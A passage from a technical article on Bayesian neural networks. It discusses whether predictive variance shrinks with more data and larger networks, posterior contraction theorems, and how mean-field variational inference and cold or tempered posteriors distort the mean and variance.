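A network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units has 10,000 hidden weights, so 200,000 candidates cover very little of the space of possible weights. Even 18 weights have 262,144 combinations of signs, more than the number of candidates. The result is exact for the finite prior, but as an approximation to the Gaussian prior it is a Monte Carlo estimate that may depend on a few draws.

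Fisher and Marzouk tested this by changing $J$. The number of significant candidates followed a similar pattern whether there were 20, 2,000 or 200,000 candidates in total, so the finding that several components can remain does not depend on a large $J$. But the predictive variance could be sensitive to $J$. They also found that the range of marginal likelihoods widened as $n$ grew, so a larger training set needs more candidates to cover the hidden weights adequately. The size of the reported fall in variance is therefore less certain than the existence of several peaks.

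If the list were longer, one new candidate might fit so much better than the others that it holds most of the probability, or new components might fill the gaps between the existing peaks and leave one broad hump. Fisher and Marzouk point out that in the second case, an approximation based on a single good candidate would still understate the uncertainty.

Some evidence suggests that the gaps fill in, at least for the weights. Kobialka and colleagues sampled the posterior of ReLU networks with continuous Gaussian priors, drawing up to ten million samples from 10,000 separate chains. The distributions of individual weights and pairs of weights were smoother and less fragmented in larger networks than in small ones. They also combined predictions from increasing numbers of chains, and the probability given to test labels stopped improving noticeably after about 10 to 20 chains.

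That doesn't settle whether the predictive distribution at a given input has one peak. Different weights can produce the same function, so joining separate regions of weight space need not change the predictions. Conversely, the distribution of each weight on its own can be smooth even when different combinations of weights make quite different predictions.

### The prior variance was probably 1.47

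Any variance ratio from these experiments also depends on the prior variance. Fisher and Marzouk state that they set $c=2\pi/(\pi-1)$, about 2.93, to give the prior predictive distribution a variance of 1, but the formula for the prior variance gives a larger variance.

The weighted sum entering a hidden unit has variance $c|x|^2/d$, which is close to $c$ for a typical input. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) notes that the expected square of a ReLU unit is exactly half the variance of its input when that input is symmetric around zero. With output weights of mean zero and variance $1/p$, the prior variance of the latent output equals this expected square, which is $c/2$, or about 1.47. Adding the noise variance gives 1.48.

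*Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (Brock, De and Smith, 2021) uses the same constant for a different kind of layer. It starts from the variance of a rectified standard Gaussian, $\tfrac12(1-1/\pi)$, instead of the expected square, and multiplying this variance by $c$ gives exactly 1. Its layers subtract the average of the weights entering each unit, which removes the effect of the positive mean that all ReLU units share. Fisher and Marzouk describe independent Gaussian output weights without subtracting this average, so the squared mean of the hidden units, $c/(2\pi)\approx0.47$, adds to the variance.

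In *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, Luther and Seung (2019) split the total variance over random networks and random inputs into two parts. The first is the variance across inputs within a fixed network, averaged over networks, and the second is the square of a network's mean output across inputs, also averaged over networks. For Fisher and Marzouk's prior, these are 1 and 0.47. The outputs of a typical network from this prior therefore vary across inputs about as much as the labels do, but the prior predictive variance at a single input includes both parts.

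If the experiments used the printed constant, the prior variance was 1.47, and dividing the posterior variance by 1 would make the ratio 47% too large. A latent posterior variance of 0.5, for example, would be 34% of the prior variance, not 50%. The variance would still have fallen, and by more than dividing by 1 suggests.

The value 1.47 is an average over test inputs, because the prior variance is proportional to $|x|^2$. One standard deviation either side of this average spans about 0.8 to 2.1 with 10 input dimensions, and 1.40 to 1.53 with 1,000. Calculating a precise ratio for the smaller networks would require the length of the particular test input.

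### Narrow intervals and unmeasured errors

Fisher and Marzouk did not measure coverage, the fraction of intervals that contain the true value, so their results do not show whether the narrower distributions were reliable. The distributions could be too narrow, and this risk is clearest when one candidate dominates and there are many more training points than hidden units. With 200 training points, 100 hidden units and noise variance 0.01, the latent variance within a component at a new input is roughly 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1. Because $s_j(x)$ does not depend on the labels, the standard deviation would still be 0.1 even if the candidate's predictions were typically wrong by 0.5.

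## Does the variance go to zero as the data and the network grow?

Whether the variance goes to zero depends on how fast the data grow compared with the input dimension and the size of the network. If all three grow in proportion, part of the predictive variance remains. If the input dimension stays fixed while the data grow, several theorems show that the variance goes to zero, though most of them assume priors other than the usual independent Gaussian.

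### Hidden weights constructed to fit the labels

Fisher and Marzouk argue against contraction. A random list of hidden weights can miss the settings that fit the labels best, so Fisher and Marzouk also constructed hidden weights with nearly the highest possible marginal likelihood.

The marginal likelihood depends on the hidden weights only through the kernel matrix $K$ at the training inputs. If $K$ could be any positive semidefinite matrix, the best choice would be

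$$K=\Big(1-\frac{\sigma^2}{|y|^2}\Big)\,yy^\top$$

This kernel has a single feature, the vector of labels. ReLU units cannot produce it if some labels are positive and others negative, because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the entries of $K$ cannot be negative either. Fisher and Marzouk set the negative entries of $yy^\top$ to zero and conjecture that this is about the best a ReLU network can do. The resulting kernel has two features. One matches the positive labels and is zero at the other training points, and the other does the same for the negative labels.

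Many settings of the hidden weights give this kernel. Fisher and Marzouk took ten rotations of the matrix of hidden values that keep every value nonnegative. A ReLU unit with output zero could have had any negative input, so they drew ten sets of such inputs, which they call preimages. They also drew ten "column space" samples, which change the hidden weights without changing the hidden values at the training inputs. Combining these gives 1,000 candidates.

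With 0.7 training points per input dimension, the predictive variance rose as $n$, $p$ and $d$ grew together. For each network size, Fisher and Marzouk took the median variance over ten test inputs and averaged it over ten sets of labels.

Fisher and Marzouk conclude that the network cannot completely "forget" its prior, whereas a model with a fixed number of parameters does so once there are enough data. If the variance persists, the data have not distinguished between hidden weights that the prior allows, so the spread of the predictions still comes from the prior. They suggest that the variance may rise because the network becomes more overparameterised as it grows. With 100 inputs, 70 training points and 170 hidden units, there are 245 weights per training point. Tripling all three numbers raises this to 731.

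### How much of the result comes from the construction

The optimum for ReLU is only a conjecture, but this matters little. For 70 labels of variance 1, with noise variance 0.01 and the same sum of squares for the positive labels as for the negative ones, the log marginal likelihood of the two-feature kernel is only 4.2 below that of the unrestricted optimum, which no network can exceed. For a kernel equal to the identity matrix, the shortfall is 191.

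The choice of prior matters much more. All 1,000 candidates have the same marginal likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves them equally probable, and the data cannot reduce the disagreement between them. The labels were already used to construct the candidates. The data also determine each candidate's output weights in only two directions, however many training points there are, because the kernel has two features. The prior is unchanged in all other directions.

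Fisher and Marzouk think it reasonable that a posterior under the usual Gaussian prior might contain such weights. They compared the constructed weights with draws from the prior and found similar distributions, slightly wider for the constructed weights. They note that this comparison ignores correlations between weights. Those correlations make the construction extremely improbable. To produce the kernel exactly, each hidden unit must be active at exactly the points with positive labels, at exactly those with negative labels, or at none. If the training inputs are orthogonal, a random unit is active at each point with probability one half, independently of the others. With 70 points, it therefore has one of the three permitted patterns with probability $3/2^{70}$. The probability that all 170 units do is about $e^{-8000}$. The constructed kernel makes the labels more probable than the identity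 kernel does by a factor of about $e^{187}$, which is far too small to compensate.

The experiment therefore shows that very different functions can fit the training data almost perfectly at every size tested. It does not measure the posterior variance under a Gaussian prior. The displayed examples also stop at 300 input dimensions. With the random list, the variance near $n=p$ instead fell as the sizes grew in proportion, though Fisher and Marzouk suspect that this is an artifact of the finite list.

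Some variance does remain when the network grows this way, but for a simpler reason than overfitted hidden layers. The construction is only guaranteed to exist if $n\le d$, and with fewer training points than input dimensions, even Bayesian linear regression cannot determine all its coefficients. When $n/d=0.7$ and there is no noise, 30% of the prior variance remains at a typical input, whether there are 100 dimensions or a million. In the linear networks that Hanin and Zlokapa solved, the corresponding figure is $0.3\,r$, which also stays constant if the ratios and the relative size of the labels do. Some variance therefore also remains in the exact linear theory, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to rise.

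### How many training points would be enough?

More data points than input dimensions $d$ would help, but a fixed multiple of $d$ is still too few for the variance of a wide nonlinear network to go to zero. The evidence comes from work on the Bayes-optimal error, the smallest expected squared error any method can achieve when the model generates the data. The posterior mean achieves this error, which equals the average posterior variance, so results about the error also apply to the variance.

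*Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) studies data generated by a deep nonlinear network with random weights, where the network's widths and the number of training points are proportional to the input dimension. It concludes that no method can learn more than a linear approximation to the network in this setting. Its formula for the error is a conjecture derived with methods from statistical physics.

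In the kernel of a very wide ReLU network, a constant accounts for $1/\pi$, or 32%, of the prior variance at a typical high-dimensional input, the linear part for 50%, and nonlinear functions for the other 18%. If the data can determine only the constant and linear parts, the average variance ratio cannot fall below about 0.18, even with 100 training points per input dimension.

In a network whose width is proportional to $d$, the number of weights grows as $d^2$, so it is natural to let the number of training points, $n$, grow at that rate too. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) derives the error in this case for one hidden layer with a quadratic activation. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, give an approximate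 theory for any activation. They find that as $n/d^2$ increases, the error falls slowly at first, while the data determine only certain nonlinear combinations of the weights that generated them. Beyond a sharp transition, the posterior can align with those weights and the error falls faster, although practical algorithms may have difficulty finding this solution.

For a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, the relevant number of training points is therefore closer to 10,000 than to 100. This is around the point where the network stops being overparameterised.

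### Theorems that prove contraction

Contraction theorems fix the input dimension and the function that generates the labels, and let $n$ go to infinity. The network may grow with $n$.

Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, prove such a theorem for deep ReLU networks. They assume that the true function is bounded by 1 and belongs to a Besov space, a broad class that includes some functions with jumps and allows a different smoothness $s_i$ in each input direction. They also assume that the inputs have a bounded density and the noise is Gaussian. The network's depth is proportional to $\log n$ and its width to $n^{1/(2s+1)}$, where $1/s=\sum_i 1/s_i$. They clip its output to between −1 and 1.

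The prior sets most weights to exactly zero and draws the others from a distribution such as a Gaussian. A continuous prior also works if it places nearly all its probability extremely close to zero. The ordinary posterior then concentrates around the true function, with a root-mean-square distance of order

$$n^{-s/(2s+1)}(\log n)^{3/2}$$

A version with random width and sparsity achieves the same rate without knowing how smooth the function is.

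Suppose there are four inputs and the function has smoothness 2 in each. Then $s=1/2$, and the main factor in the rate is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. At $n=10{,}000$ this factor is 0.1, but the logarithmic factor is about 28. The theorem therefore describes the long-run trend but gives no useful bound for a dataset of that size. If every unspecified constant were 1, the network would have about 92,000 possible weights, with only about 920 non-zero. It would be overparameterised only if we count the zeros, because it would have far fewer non-zero weights than training points.

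Kong and Kim proved contraction for fully connected networks with Gaussian weights, so sparsity is not essential. The network size again depends on $n$.

Because the outputs are bounded, this kind of contraction also makes the predictive variance vanish. Let $f_0$ be the true function and $\|f-f_0\|$ the root-mean-square distance over the input distribution. The variance at any input is at most the posterior mean of $(f-f_0)^2$ there. Averaging over inputs gives, for any distance $\epsilon$,

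$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid D)\big]\le\epsilon^2+4\,\Pr\big(\|f-f_0\|>\epsilon\mid D\big)$$

The 4 appears because two functions between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so their squared difference is at most 4. As $n$ grows, the probability goes to zero for any fixed $\epsilon$, so the average variance does too. The average is over inputs like those in the training data, and the variance can remain large elsewhere.

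#### One prior for every dataset size

In the theorems so far, the prior changes with the amount of data. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel, 2026) removes this dependence for networks with one hidden layer. Its prior makes the width random. For example, the probability of a width can halve with each additional hidden unit, so every width is possible but large ones are rare. The weights can have uniform, Gaussian or heavy-tailed Student-t distributions.

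They assume that the true function is bounded and that its value changes by at most a constant times $|x-x'|^\beta$ between two inputs, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The squared error then falls at the rate

$$\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

which is the best possible rate for this class apart from the logarithm.

The result holds for a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1, giving the data less weight than Bayes' rule does. The proof gives no bound for the ordinary posterior. To control the squared error, Nguyen and colleagues also clip the sampled functions at a level estimated from the data.

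Their Gaussian prior gives the output weights a variance of $k^{3/d}$ at width $k$, which grows with the width, whereas the usual prior's variance shrinks as $1/k$. Approximating some functions takes large output weights, and a Gaussian with fixed variance makes these too improbable to satisfy the condition in the proof. The $1/k$ rule makes them even less probable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so this does not prove that the posterior fails to contract under the usual prior.

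In simulations with one input and up to 4,096 training points, the squared error fell about as fast as the theorem guarantees for $\beta=1$, and faster for $\beta=1/2$. The networks had at most 64 hidden units, or 192 weights, so the larger datasets had many more points than the networks had weights. In every fit shown, the 95% interval missed the true value at a sharp notch in the function, so the intervals were not reliable there despite the contraction.

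The posterior can contract even when the network has as many hidden units as training points. *Leveraging tails for adaptation* (2026) proves near-optimal rates for a one-hidden-layer network of width $n$, again with a fractional posterior. The prior is heavy-tailed and its scale shrinks as $n$ grows, so most weights are tiny but a few can be large. According to Nguyen and colleagues, only the output weights are random in the adaptive version.

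### Why the theorems and the growth experiment are compatible

The theorems assume a fixed number of inputs $d$, while the growth experiment increases $d$ with the number of training points $n$. In Bayesian linear regression, whether the variance ratio shrinks depends on this difference. With 100 inputs and noise variance 0.01, going from 70 to 1,000 training points reduces the ratio from about 0.3 to about 0.001. If $d$ grows with $n$ so that $n/d$ stays at 0.7, the ratio stays near 0.3 however large $n$ is.

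The rates depend strongly on the dimension. With $\beta=1$ and the logarithm ignored, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data with one input and $2^{51}$ (about two million billion) times as much with 100 inputs. Such a guarantee is of no practical use for a network with 100 inputs and 70 training points, even though it would eventually apply if the number of inputs stopped growing.

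Overparameterisation alone therefore does not determine whether the variance goes to zero. In the growth experiment, the number of weights per training point rose, but so did the number of input directions without data. Separating the two effects would require adding hidden units while keeping the inputs and the data fixed. As the number of hidden units goes to infinity, the variance converges to the value given by the NNGP formula, and further data can only lower it.

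### Uncertain weights and certain predictions

In the earlier linear network with one input and $M$ hidden units, whose slope is a sum of $M$ products of weights, the weights stayed uncertain although the predictions were certain. Kobialka and colleagues also calculate the size of this effect. If the slope is fixed at $b$ and every weight has prior variance $\tau^2$, each weight has mean zero and variance

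$$\tau^2+O(M^{-2})$$

which approaches the prior value as redundancy grows. The information about the slope is in the covariances. The two weights of each hidden unit have covariance $b/M$, and the $M$ covariances add up to $b$. With 100 units, $b=1$ and $\tau=1$, the correlation within each unit is only about 0.01, yet the slope is exactly 1. Before conditioning, its variance was 100.

For general networks, they approximate the posterior near a good fit by a Gaussian. Small weight changes in some directions leave the outputs at all training inputs the same, and in these directions the approximate posterior covariance equals the prior covariance. The network with 170 hidden units and 70 training points has at least 17,100 such directions.

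We can't tell from this whether the predictions are certain. In the earlier model with two weights, the remaining freedom in the weights left predictions away from the observed input uncertain, but in the linear network with one input it affects no prediction.

Weights that resemble the prior also do not show that the posterior has ignored the data. Kobialka and colleagues sampled two networks of different sizes that both performed well, and found intricate correlations between the weights even in the larger one. They attribute the resemblance to looking at one weight at a time when many directions in weight space do not affect the fit.

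#### Swapping and splitting hidden units

*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies the case where the data eventually identify the function but not the weights. If the posterior concentrates on weight settings that all represent the same function, the predictive variance goes to zero, but the weights can remain uncertain however much data there is.

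The simplest case is swapping two hidden units along with their weights, which leaves the network's function unchanged. If the output weights are 1 and −1, and the posterior gives equal probability to both orders, each output weight has variance 1 while the function has variance zero.

Extra hidden units let the weights vary continuously without changing the function. A ReLU unit can split into two copies, with all the weights of one multiplied by $\sqrt c$ and those of the other by $\sqrt{1-c}$. The copies contribute shares $c$ and $1-c$ of the original output, so the function stays the same. The sum of the squared weights also stays the same, so a Gaussian prior gives the weights the same density for every $c$. For five inputs and two copies, Rügamer's formula gives $c$ a Beta(3,3) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.19. More data do not reduce it.

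These formulas cover only the weights with the smallest sum of squares that represent the function. The variance of each redundant weight then falls as $1/M$, instead of approaching the prior variance as in the linear example. A fixed Gaussian prior also permits larger weights that represent the same function, such as those obtained by doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weight, so the full uncertainty about the weights can be greater than the formulas give.

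Rügamer tested the theory on data from a network with five inputs and five hidden units, using between 64 and 16,384 training points. When the fitted network also had five hidden units, its predictions converged to the true function as the data grew. The total variance of the weights stayed constant, but the variance within a single ordering of the units vanished. In wider networks, the shares of split units closely matched the distributions given by the theory. The widest network had only 240 weights, so for most dataset sizes there were more points than weights. The experiments confirm that redundancy alone does not keep predictions uncertain, but they do not test whether predictions become certain when data are scarce.

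#### Weight uncertainty that rises with more data

In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) found that the two kinds of uncertainty moved in opposite directions. They predicted molecular properties with a graph neural network, which represents each molecule as atoms connected by bonds. Only the output layer was Bayesian. The rest of the network learned fixed weights that turned each molecule into 64 features.

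As the training data increased from 1% to 20% of the available set, the average posterior standard deviation of the output weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, while the predictive standard deviation fell. The same pattern appeared on five other molecular datasets.

The formula for the predictive variance explains how this is possible. The approximation treats the output weights as independent, so if $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of its weight, the variance is approximately

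$$\sum_i z_i^2\sigma_i^2$$

An uncertain weight adds little to the predictive variance if its feature is close to zero. Suppose two features both equal 1, and their weights both have standard deviation 0.05. The predictive variance is then 0.005. If the standard deviations change to 0.03 and 0.19, their average rises to 0.11. But if the second feature also shrinks to 0.1, the predictive variance falls to 0.0013.

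Choi and colleagues observed this kind of shift, with the features increasingly concentrated on the low-variance weights. When they added penalties that disrupted this pattern, predictive uncertainty rose. But the penalties also made the predictions less accurate and changed other properties of the features, so the test does not establish that disrupting the pattern caused the rise.

They do not regard the result as a failure of contraction theory, which applies to the exact posterior of a model specified in advance. Here the features changed with the data, so an output weight did not mean the same thing at 1% of the data as at 20%. The reported variance also leaves out uncertainty about the weights that produce the features.

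## Do approximate posteriors reduce the variance as the exact one does?

Approximate posteriors can reduce the predictive variance much less or much more than the exact posterior does, depending on the method, the network and the input. Mean-field variational inference (MFVI), the most common variational method for BNNs, tends to leave too much variance at inputs like the training data and too little at others. In very wide networks, it can leave the variance at its prior value.

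### What MFVI optimises

Variational inference uses optimisation to find the distribution $Q$ closest to the posterior within a family of simple distributions over the weights. In MFVI, the family contains every Gaussian in which the weights are independent, each with its own mean and variance.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $Q$ to the posterior. Nobody can compute it directly for a large network, because it contains the intractable $p(D)$. But $p(D)$ does not depend on $Q$, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising

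$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

This quantity is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Its first term rewards fitting the labels, and its second penalises moving away from the prior. If a weight has a standard normal prior, giving it mean $\mu$ and variance $s$ costs

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+s-1-\log s\big)$$

and the costs add up over the weights. Reducing the variance of one weight from 1 to 0.01 costs 1.8, so doing this for 10,000 weights costs about 18,000.

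The exact posterior can avoid much of this penalty by storing information in the covariances between weights, as in the linear network whose slope was certain although its weights were not. MFVI sets those covariances to zero, so to represent the same slope it has to change the means and variances of individual weights, and each change adds to the penalty.

### Wide networks that ignore the data

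*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any fixed dataset, the predictive distribution of the best MFVI approximation converges to the prior predictive distribution as the width grows. The result holds for fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian noise and an odd activation function ($\phi(-a)=-\phi(a)$) of limited slope, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). The exact posterior of the same networks converges to the NNGP posterior, which depends on the data.

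With one hidden layer, the proof for the mean is short. Under MFVI the output weights are independent of the hidden weights, so the mean output is a sum of products, one for each hidden unit, of the mean output weight and the mean hidden value. Because $\phi$ is odd, the mean hidden value is zero unless the hidden weights or biases have non-zero means. Both layers therefore have to move away from the prior, and the penalty limits how far they can go. With weights scaled to have standard normal priors, this gives

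$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q f(x)\big|\le\frac{2}{\sqrt p}\Big(1+\frac{|x|}{\sqrt d}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The best $Q$ must score at least as well as the prior, whose penalty is zero. The penalty for $Q$ therefore cannot exceed its improvement in fit over the prior, which has a bound that does not depend on the width. So the mean goes to zero as $p$ grows, and a longer argument shows that the variance goes to its prior value. As a result, the improvement in fit goes to zero, and so does the penalty.

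The bounds are too loose to apply at the widths people usually train, but in simulations the effect appeared at much smaller widths than they require. With two observations, labelled −1 and 1, the MFVI mean stayed within about 0.01 of zero in networks with more than 1,000 hidden units. With tanh units, the mean also fitted several real and synthetic datasets worse as width increased.

The theorem does not extend to ReLU networks. A ReLU unit has a positive mean that depends on the input, even under the prior. Giving every output weight a mean of $1/\sqrt p$ therefore produces a mean function that varies with $x$, while adding only 0.5 in total to the KL divergence from the prior at any width. Coker and colleagues use this to construct a dataset on which the MFVI mean does not converge to the prior mean as width grows. However, on the dataset with two observations, a very wide ReLU network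 stayed close to the prior, and on the other datasets wider ReLU networks tended to fit worse.

A more recent experiment shows that wide mean-field networks can still learn. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, used MFVI to train versions of ResNet20, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Even at 32 times the usual width, averaging over sampled weights gave nearly the same accuracy as using the mean weights. The theorem does not cover these networks because they classify images, use an activation that is not odd, and have a prior whose weight variance does not shrink with width. Accuracy also does not show whether the predictive variance matches that of the exact posterior.

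Ryum and Kang also averaged the means and standard deviations of two separately trained posteriors. The standard deviations hardly changed, but the mean weights produced a smaller signal. The ratio of squared weight-sampling noise to squared signal rose about fourfold, and most of the accuracy disappeared at the largest width. Whether a given set of weight variances harms accuracy can therefore depend on the means.

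### Too much variance near the data and too little elsewhere

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, studied MFVI in Bayesian linear regression, where they could compare it with the exact posterior. Let $f(x)=h(x)^\top w$ have $P$ weights with prior variance 1, and let $\Sigma_D$ be their exact posterior covariance, as before. MFVI finds the exact posterior mean, so only the covariance can be wrong. As a function of the MFVI variances $s_1,\dots,s_P$, twice the divergence is, up to a constant,

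$$\sum_{j=1}^P\Big(s_j\,(\Sigma_D^{-1})_{jj}-\log s_j\Big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $s_j=1/(\Sigma_D^{-1})_{jj}$. This is the posterior variance of weight $j$ given all the other weights, which is never larger than its marginal posterior variance.

To see what this does to predictions, split $\Sigma_D$ into perpendicular unit eigenvectors $a_q$ with variances $\delta_q$. Then

$$\frac1{s_j}=\sum_{q=1}^P\frac{a_{qj}^2}{\delta_q}$$

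where $a_{qj}$ is entry $j$ of $a_q$. The squares $a_{qj}^2$ sum to 1 over $q$, so the MFVI variance of each weight is a weighted harmonic mean of the $\delta_q$. The exact variance of the weight is the arithmetic mean with the same coefficients. A harmonic mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, which is why MFVI has a reputation for underestimating uncertainty.

But a harmonic mean is also never smaller than the smallest number in it. MFVI therefore gives at least as much variance as the exact posterior, and usually more, in the direction where the exact variance is lowest. With equal prior variances, this is the direction in which the training features vary most. Odgers and colleagues also prove that the ratio of MFVI variance to exact variance, averaged over the $P$ eigenvectors, is exactly 1, so if MFVI underestimates the variance in some directions, it must overestimate it in others.

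Their main theorem concerns the training inputs. Averaged over these, the MFVI variance exceeds the exact variance by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^Ps_j-\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_D\Big)(-1)$$

or, put positively, by $\sigma^2/n$ times the amount by which MFVI understates the total variance of the weights. The more it understates uncertainty about the weights, the more it overstates uncertainty about predictions at the training inputs. Test inputs with the same covariance as the training inputs have the same average excess.

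In this linear model MFVI can't raise the variance above its prior value, since every $s_j$ is at most 1. The same is true of the exact posterior, but the two variance ratios can be very different.

#### One informative direction

Suppose all the training inputs lie along the unit vector whose $P$ entries all equal $1/\sqrt P$, where $P$ is the number of weights, and the data add a total precision (inverse variance) of 100 in that direction. The exact posterior variance in that direction falls from 1 to $1/101 \approx 0.0099$ for any $P$, and stays at 1 in every perpendicular direction.

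MFVI has to divide the precision among the weights. Each weight gets $100/P$, so its variance is

$$s=\frac{1}{1+100/P}$$

and because all weights have the same variance, the predictive variance is also $s$ in every direction.

| Number of weights, $P$ | MFVI variance | Relative to exact, along the data | Relative to exact, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 9.2 | 0.09 |
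| 100 | 0.50 | 51 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 0.91 | 92 | 0.91 |

With two weights, MFVI's variance is about right along the data but far too small in the perpendicular direction. With 1,024 weights, its variance along the data stays close to the prior value, although it is about right in the perpendicular directions.

This limit requires the total precision, and therefore the length of the inputs, to stay fixed as $P$ grows. Odgers and colleagues state the limit for inputs $\varepsilon\,(1,\dots,1)$, where $\varepsilon$ has a fixed variance $\beta$. The squared length of these inputs grows in proportion to $P$, so the total precision grows too, to roughly $nP\beta/\sigma^2$, or $n\beta/\sigma^2$ per weight. The MFVI variance per unit of squared input length is then $1/(1+n\beta/\sigma^2)$ at every $P$, so with $\beta$ fixed it does not approach the prior variance. Their proof does not account for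 the smallest exact variance also falling as $1/P$ in this set-up. If $\beta$ shrinks as $1/P$, the inputs keep the same typical length and the result holds.

For a BNN with the $1/p$ rule, it is appropriate to assume that the feature vector has fixed length. If we rescale the output weights to have prior variance 1, we must divide the hidden values by $\sqrt p$, which keeps this length about constant. When the length is 1, the data add $n/(\sigma^2P)$ to the precision of each weight on average. MFVI therefore stays close to the prior if the number of features is much larger than $n/\sigma^2$, which is 10,000 for 100 training points and noise variance 0.01.

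#### Experiments

Odgers and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional curve with bell-shaped basis functions, where only the weights were unknown. The exact posterior was very similar with 16 and with 1,024 basis functions. The MFVI intervals matched the exact posterior with 16 but were much too wide with 1,024.

They then used 500 basis functions on several standard regression datasets. For each dataset, they looked for the scaling of the MFVI covariance that brought its predictions closest to the exact ones. On training inputs and similar test inputs, the best scaling factor was below 1. On test inputs with unusually high or low values of one feature, it was always higher, and often above 1. This ordering held for five measures of the distance between predictions, over 15 random splits of the data.

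There is less evidence for neural networks. Networks of width 16 and 512, trained on the same sine-shaped data with an MFVI optimiser, both fitted the data reasonably well, but the width-512 network had much wider intervals where it had seen data. This matches the prediction from linear regression, but we can't tell how much of the difference is approximation error without the exact posterior for comparison.

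### Cooling the posterior and tempering the likelihood

Multiplying the MFVI covariance by a factor $T$ has a Bayesian interpretation. A cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power $1/T$, with temperature $T < 1$. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, this multiplies the covariance by $T$ and leaves the mean unchanged. Tempering raises only the likelihood to the power $1/T$, which is equivalent to replacing the noise variance $\sigma^2$ with $T\sigma^2$. This gives the data more weight relative to the prior, so the mean changes too.

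In the model with one weight and one observation $y$, the posterior at $T=1$ has mean $y/2$ and variance 0.5. At $T=0.5$, cooling keeps the mean at $y/2$ and reduces the variance to 0.25, while tempering changes the mean to $2y/3$ and reduces the variance to 0.33.

Several studies have found that deep BNNs predict better with a cold posterior, and researchers have attributed this to data augmentation, a wrong likelihood or a wrong prior. Odgers and colleagues add another possible cause that applies even if the model is correct. If MFVI gives too much variance at typical test inputs, cooling removes some of it. In their version of the one-direction example with 1,024 weights, MFVI at $T=1$ predicted far worse than a single best setting of the weights.

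However, one temperature cannot correct the variance at every input. In the table above, matching the exact variance along the data requires $T=0.5$ with two weights and $T=0.011$ with 1,024. Matching it in a perpendicular direction requires $T=51$ with two weights and $T=1.1$ with 1,024. If $T=0.011$ were chosen because it worked on held-out data similar to the training data, the variance in the perpendicular directions would be 0.0099 instead of the exact 1.

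#### When the mean is lost as well

In linear regression, MFVI gets the mean right, but in a network with two layers of uncertain weights it can get the mean wrong as well as the variance. Zhang and Randrianarisoa worked out how much tempering would restore each one in a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs, as the width $p$ goes to infinity with the data fixed.

At the MFVI optimum, at most one hidden unit has weights with non-zero means. That unit carries the entire mean prediction, while all the units contribute to the variance. If the least-squares slope has length $R$, their equations imply that the MFVI mean is approximately the least-squares prediction multiplied by

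$$1-\frac{\sigma^2\sqrt{dp}}{nR}$$

and zero if this expression is negative. The variance depends instead on $n/(\sigma^2p)$, so it can return to its prior value at a much smaller width.

One example has 100 training points, 10 inputs, noise variance 0.01 and a slope of length 1. With 10,000 hidden units, the mean is still 97% of the least-squares prediction, but solving the equations for the variance gives a variance ratio of 0.49. The exact ratio in the wide limit is about 0.001. The mean reaches zero only at ten million hidden units. A wide MFVI network can therefore have an accurate mean prediction and a variance hundreds of times too large.

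Tempering replaces $\sigma^2$ with $T\sigma^2$. The mean then depends on $T\sqrt p$ and the variance on $Tp$, so they respond to different temperatures. With $T=t/p^c$ for constants $t$ and $c$, the limits are:

| Exponent $c$ | Limiting mean | Limiting variance |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | prior | prior |
| 1/2 | between prior and least squares if $t$ is small enough, otherwise prior | prior |
| between 1/2 and 1 | least squares | prior |
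| 1 | least squares | between zero and prior, depending on $t$ |
| above 1 | least squares | zero |

A suitable $t$ recovers the exact mean at $c=1/2$ or the exact variance at $c=1$, but no schedule of this form recovers both.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa checked this numerically with 40 training points, two inputs and noise variance 20. At their test input, the prior variance was 0.5 and the exact posterior's limiting variance was 0.25. With $c=1$ and the right $t$, MFVI matched the exact variance of 0.25, but its mean was 2.05 instead of 1.03. With $c=3/4$, the variance returned to the prior value of 0.5. The variance can approach its limit very slowly as the network widens. With $c=0.95$, it fell to 0.29 at a width of about 1,000 and had risen only to 0.36 at a width of 268 million, although its limit is 0.5.

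The conflict between mean and variance matters most when the data are weak. The exact mean is the least-squares prediction multiplied by $n/(n+d\sigma^2)$. This factor was one half in this simulation, but it is 99.9% in the example with 100 points and noise variance 0.01, so tempering to recover the variance there would hardly affect the mean. Zhang and Randrianarisoa leave open whether cooling the whole posterior could restore both the mean and the variance in a network.

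### Too little variance between clusters of data

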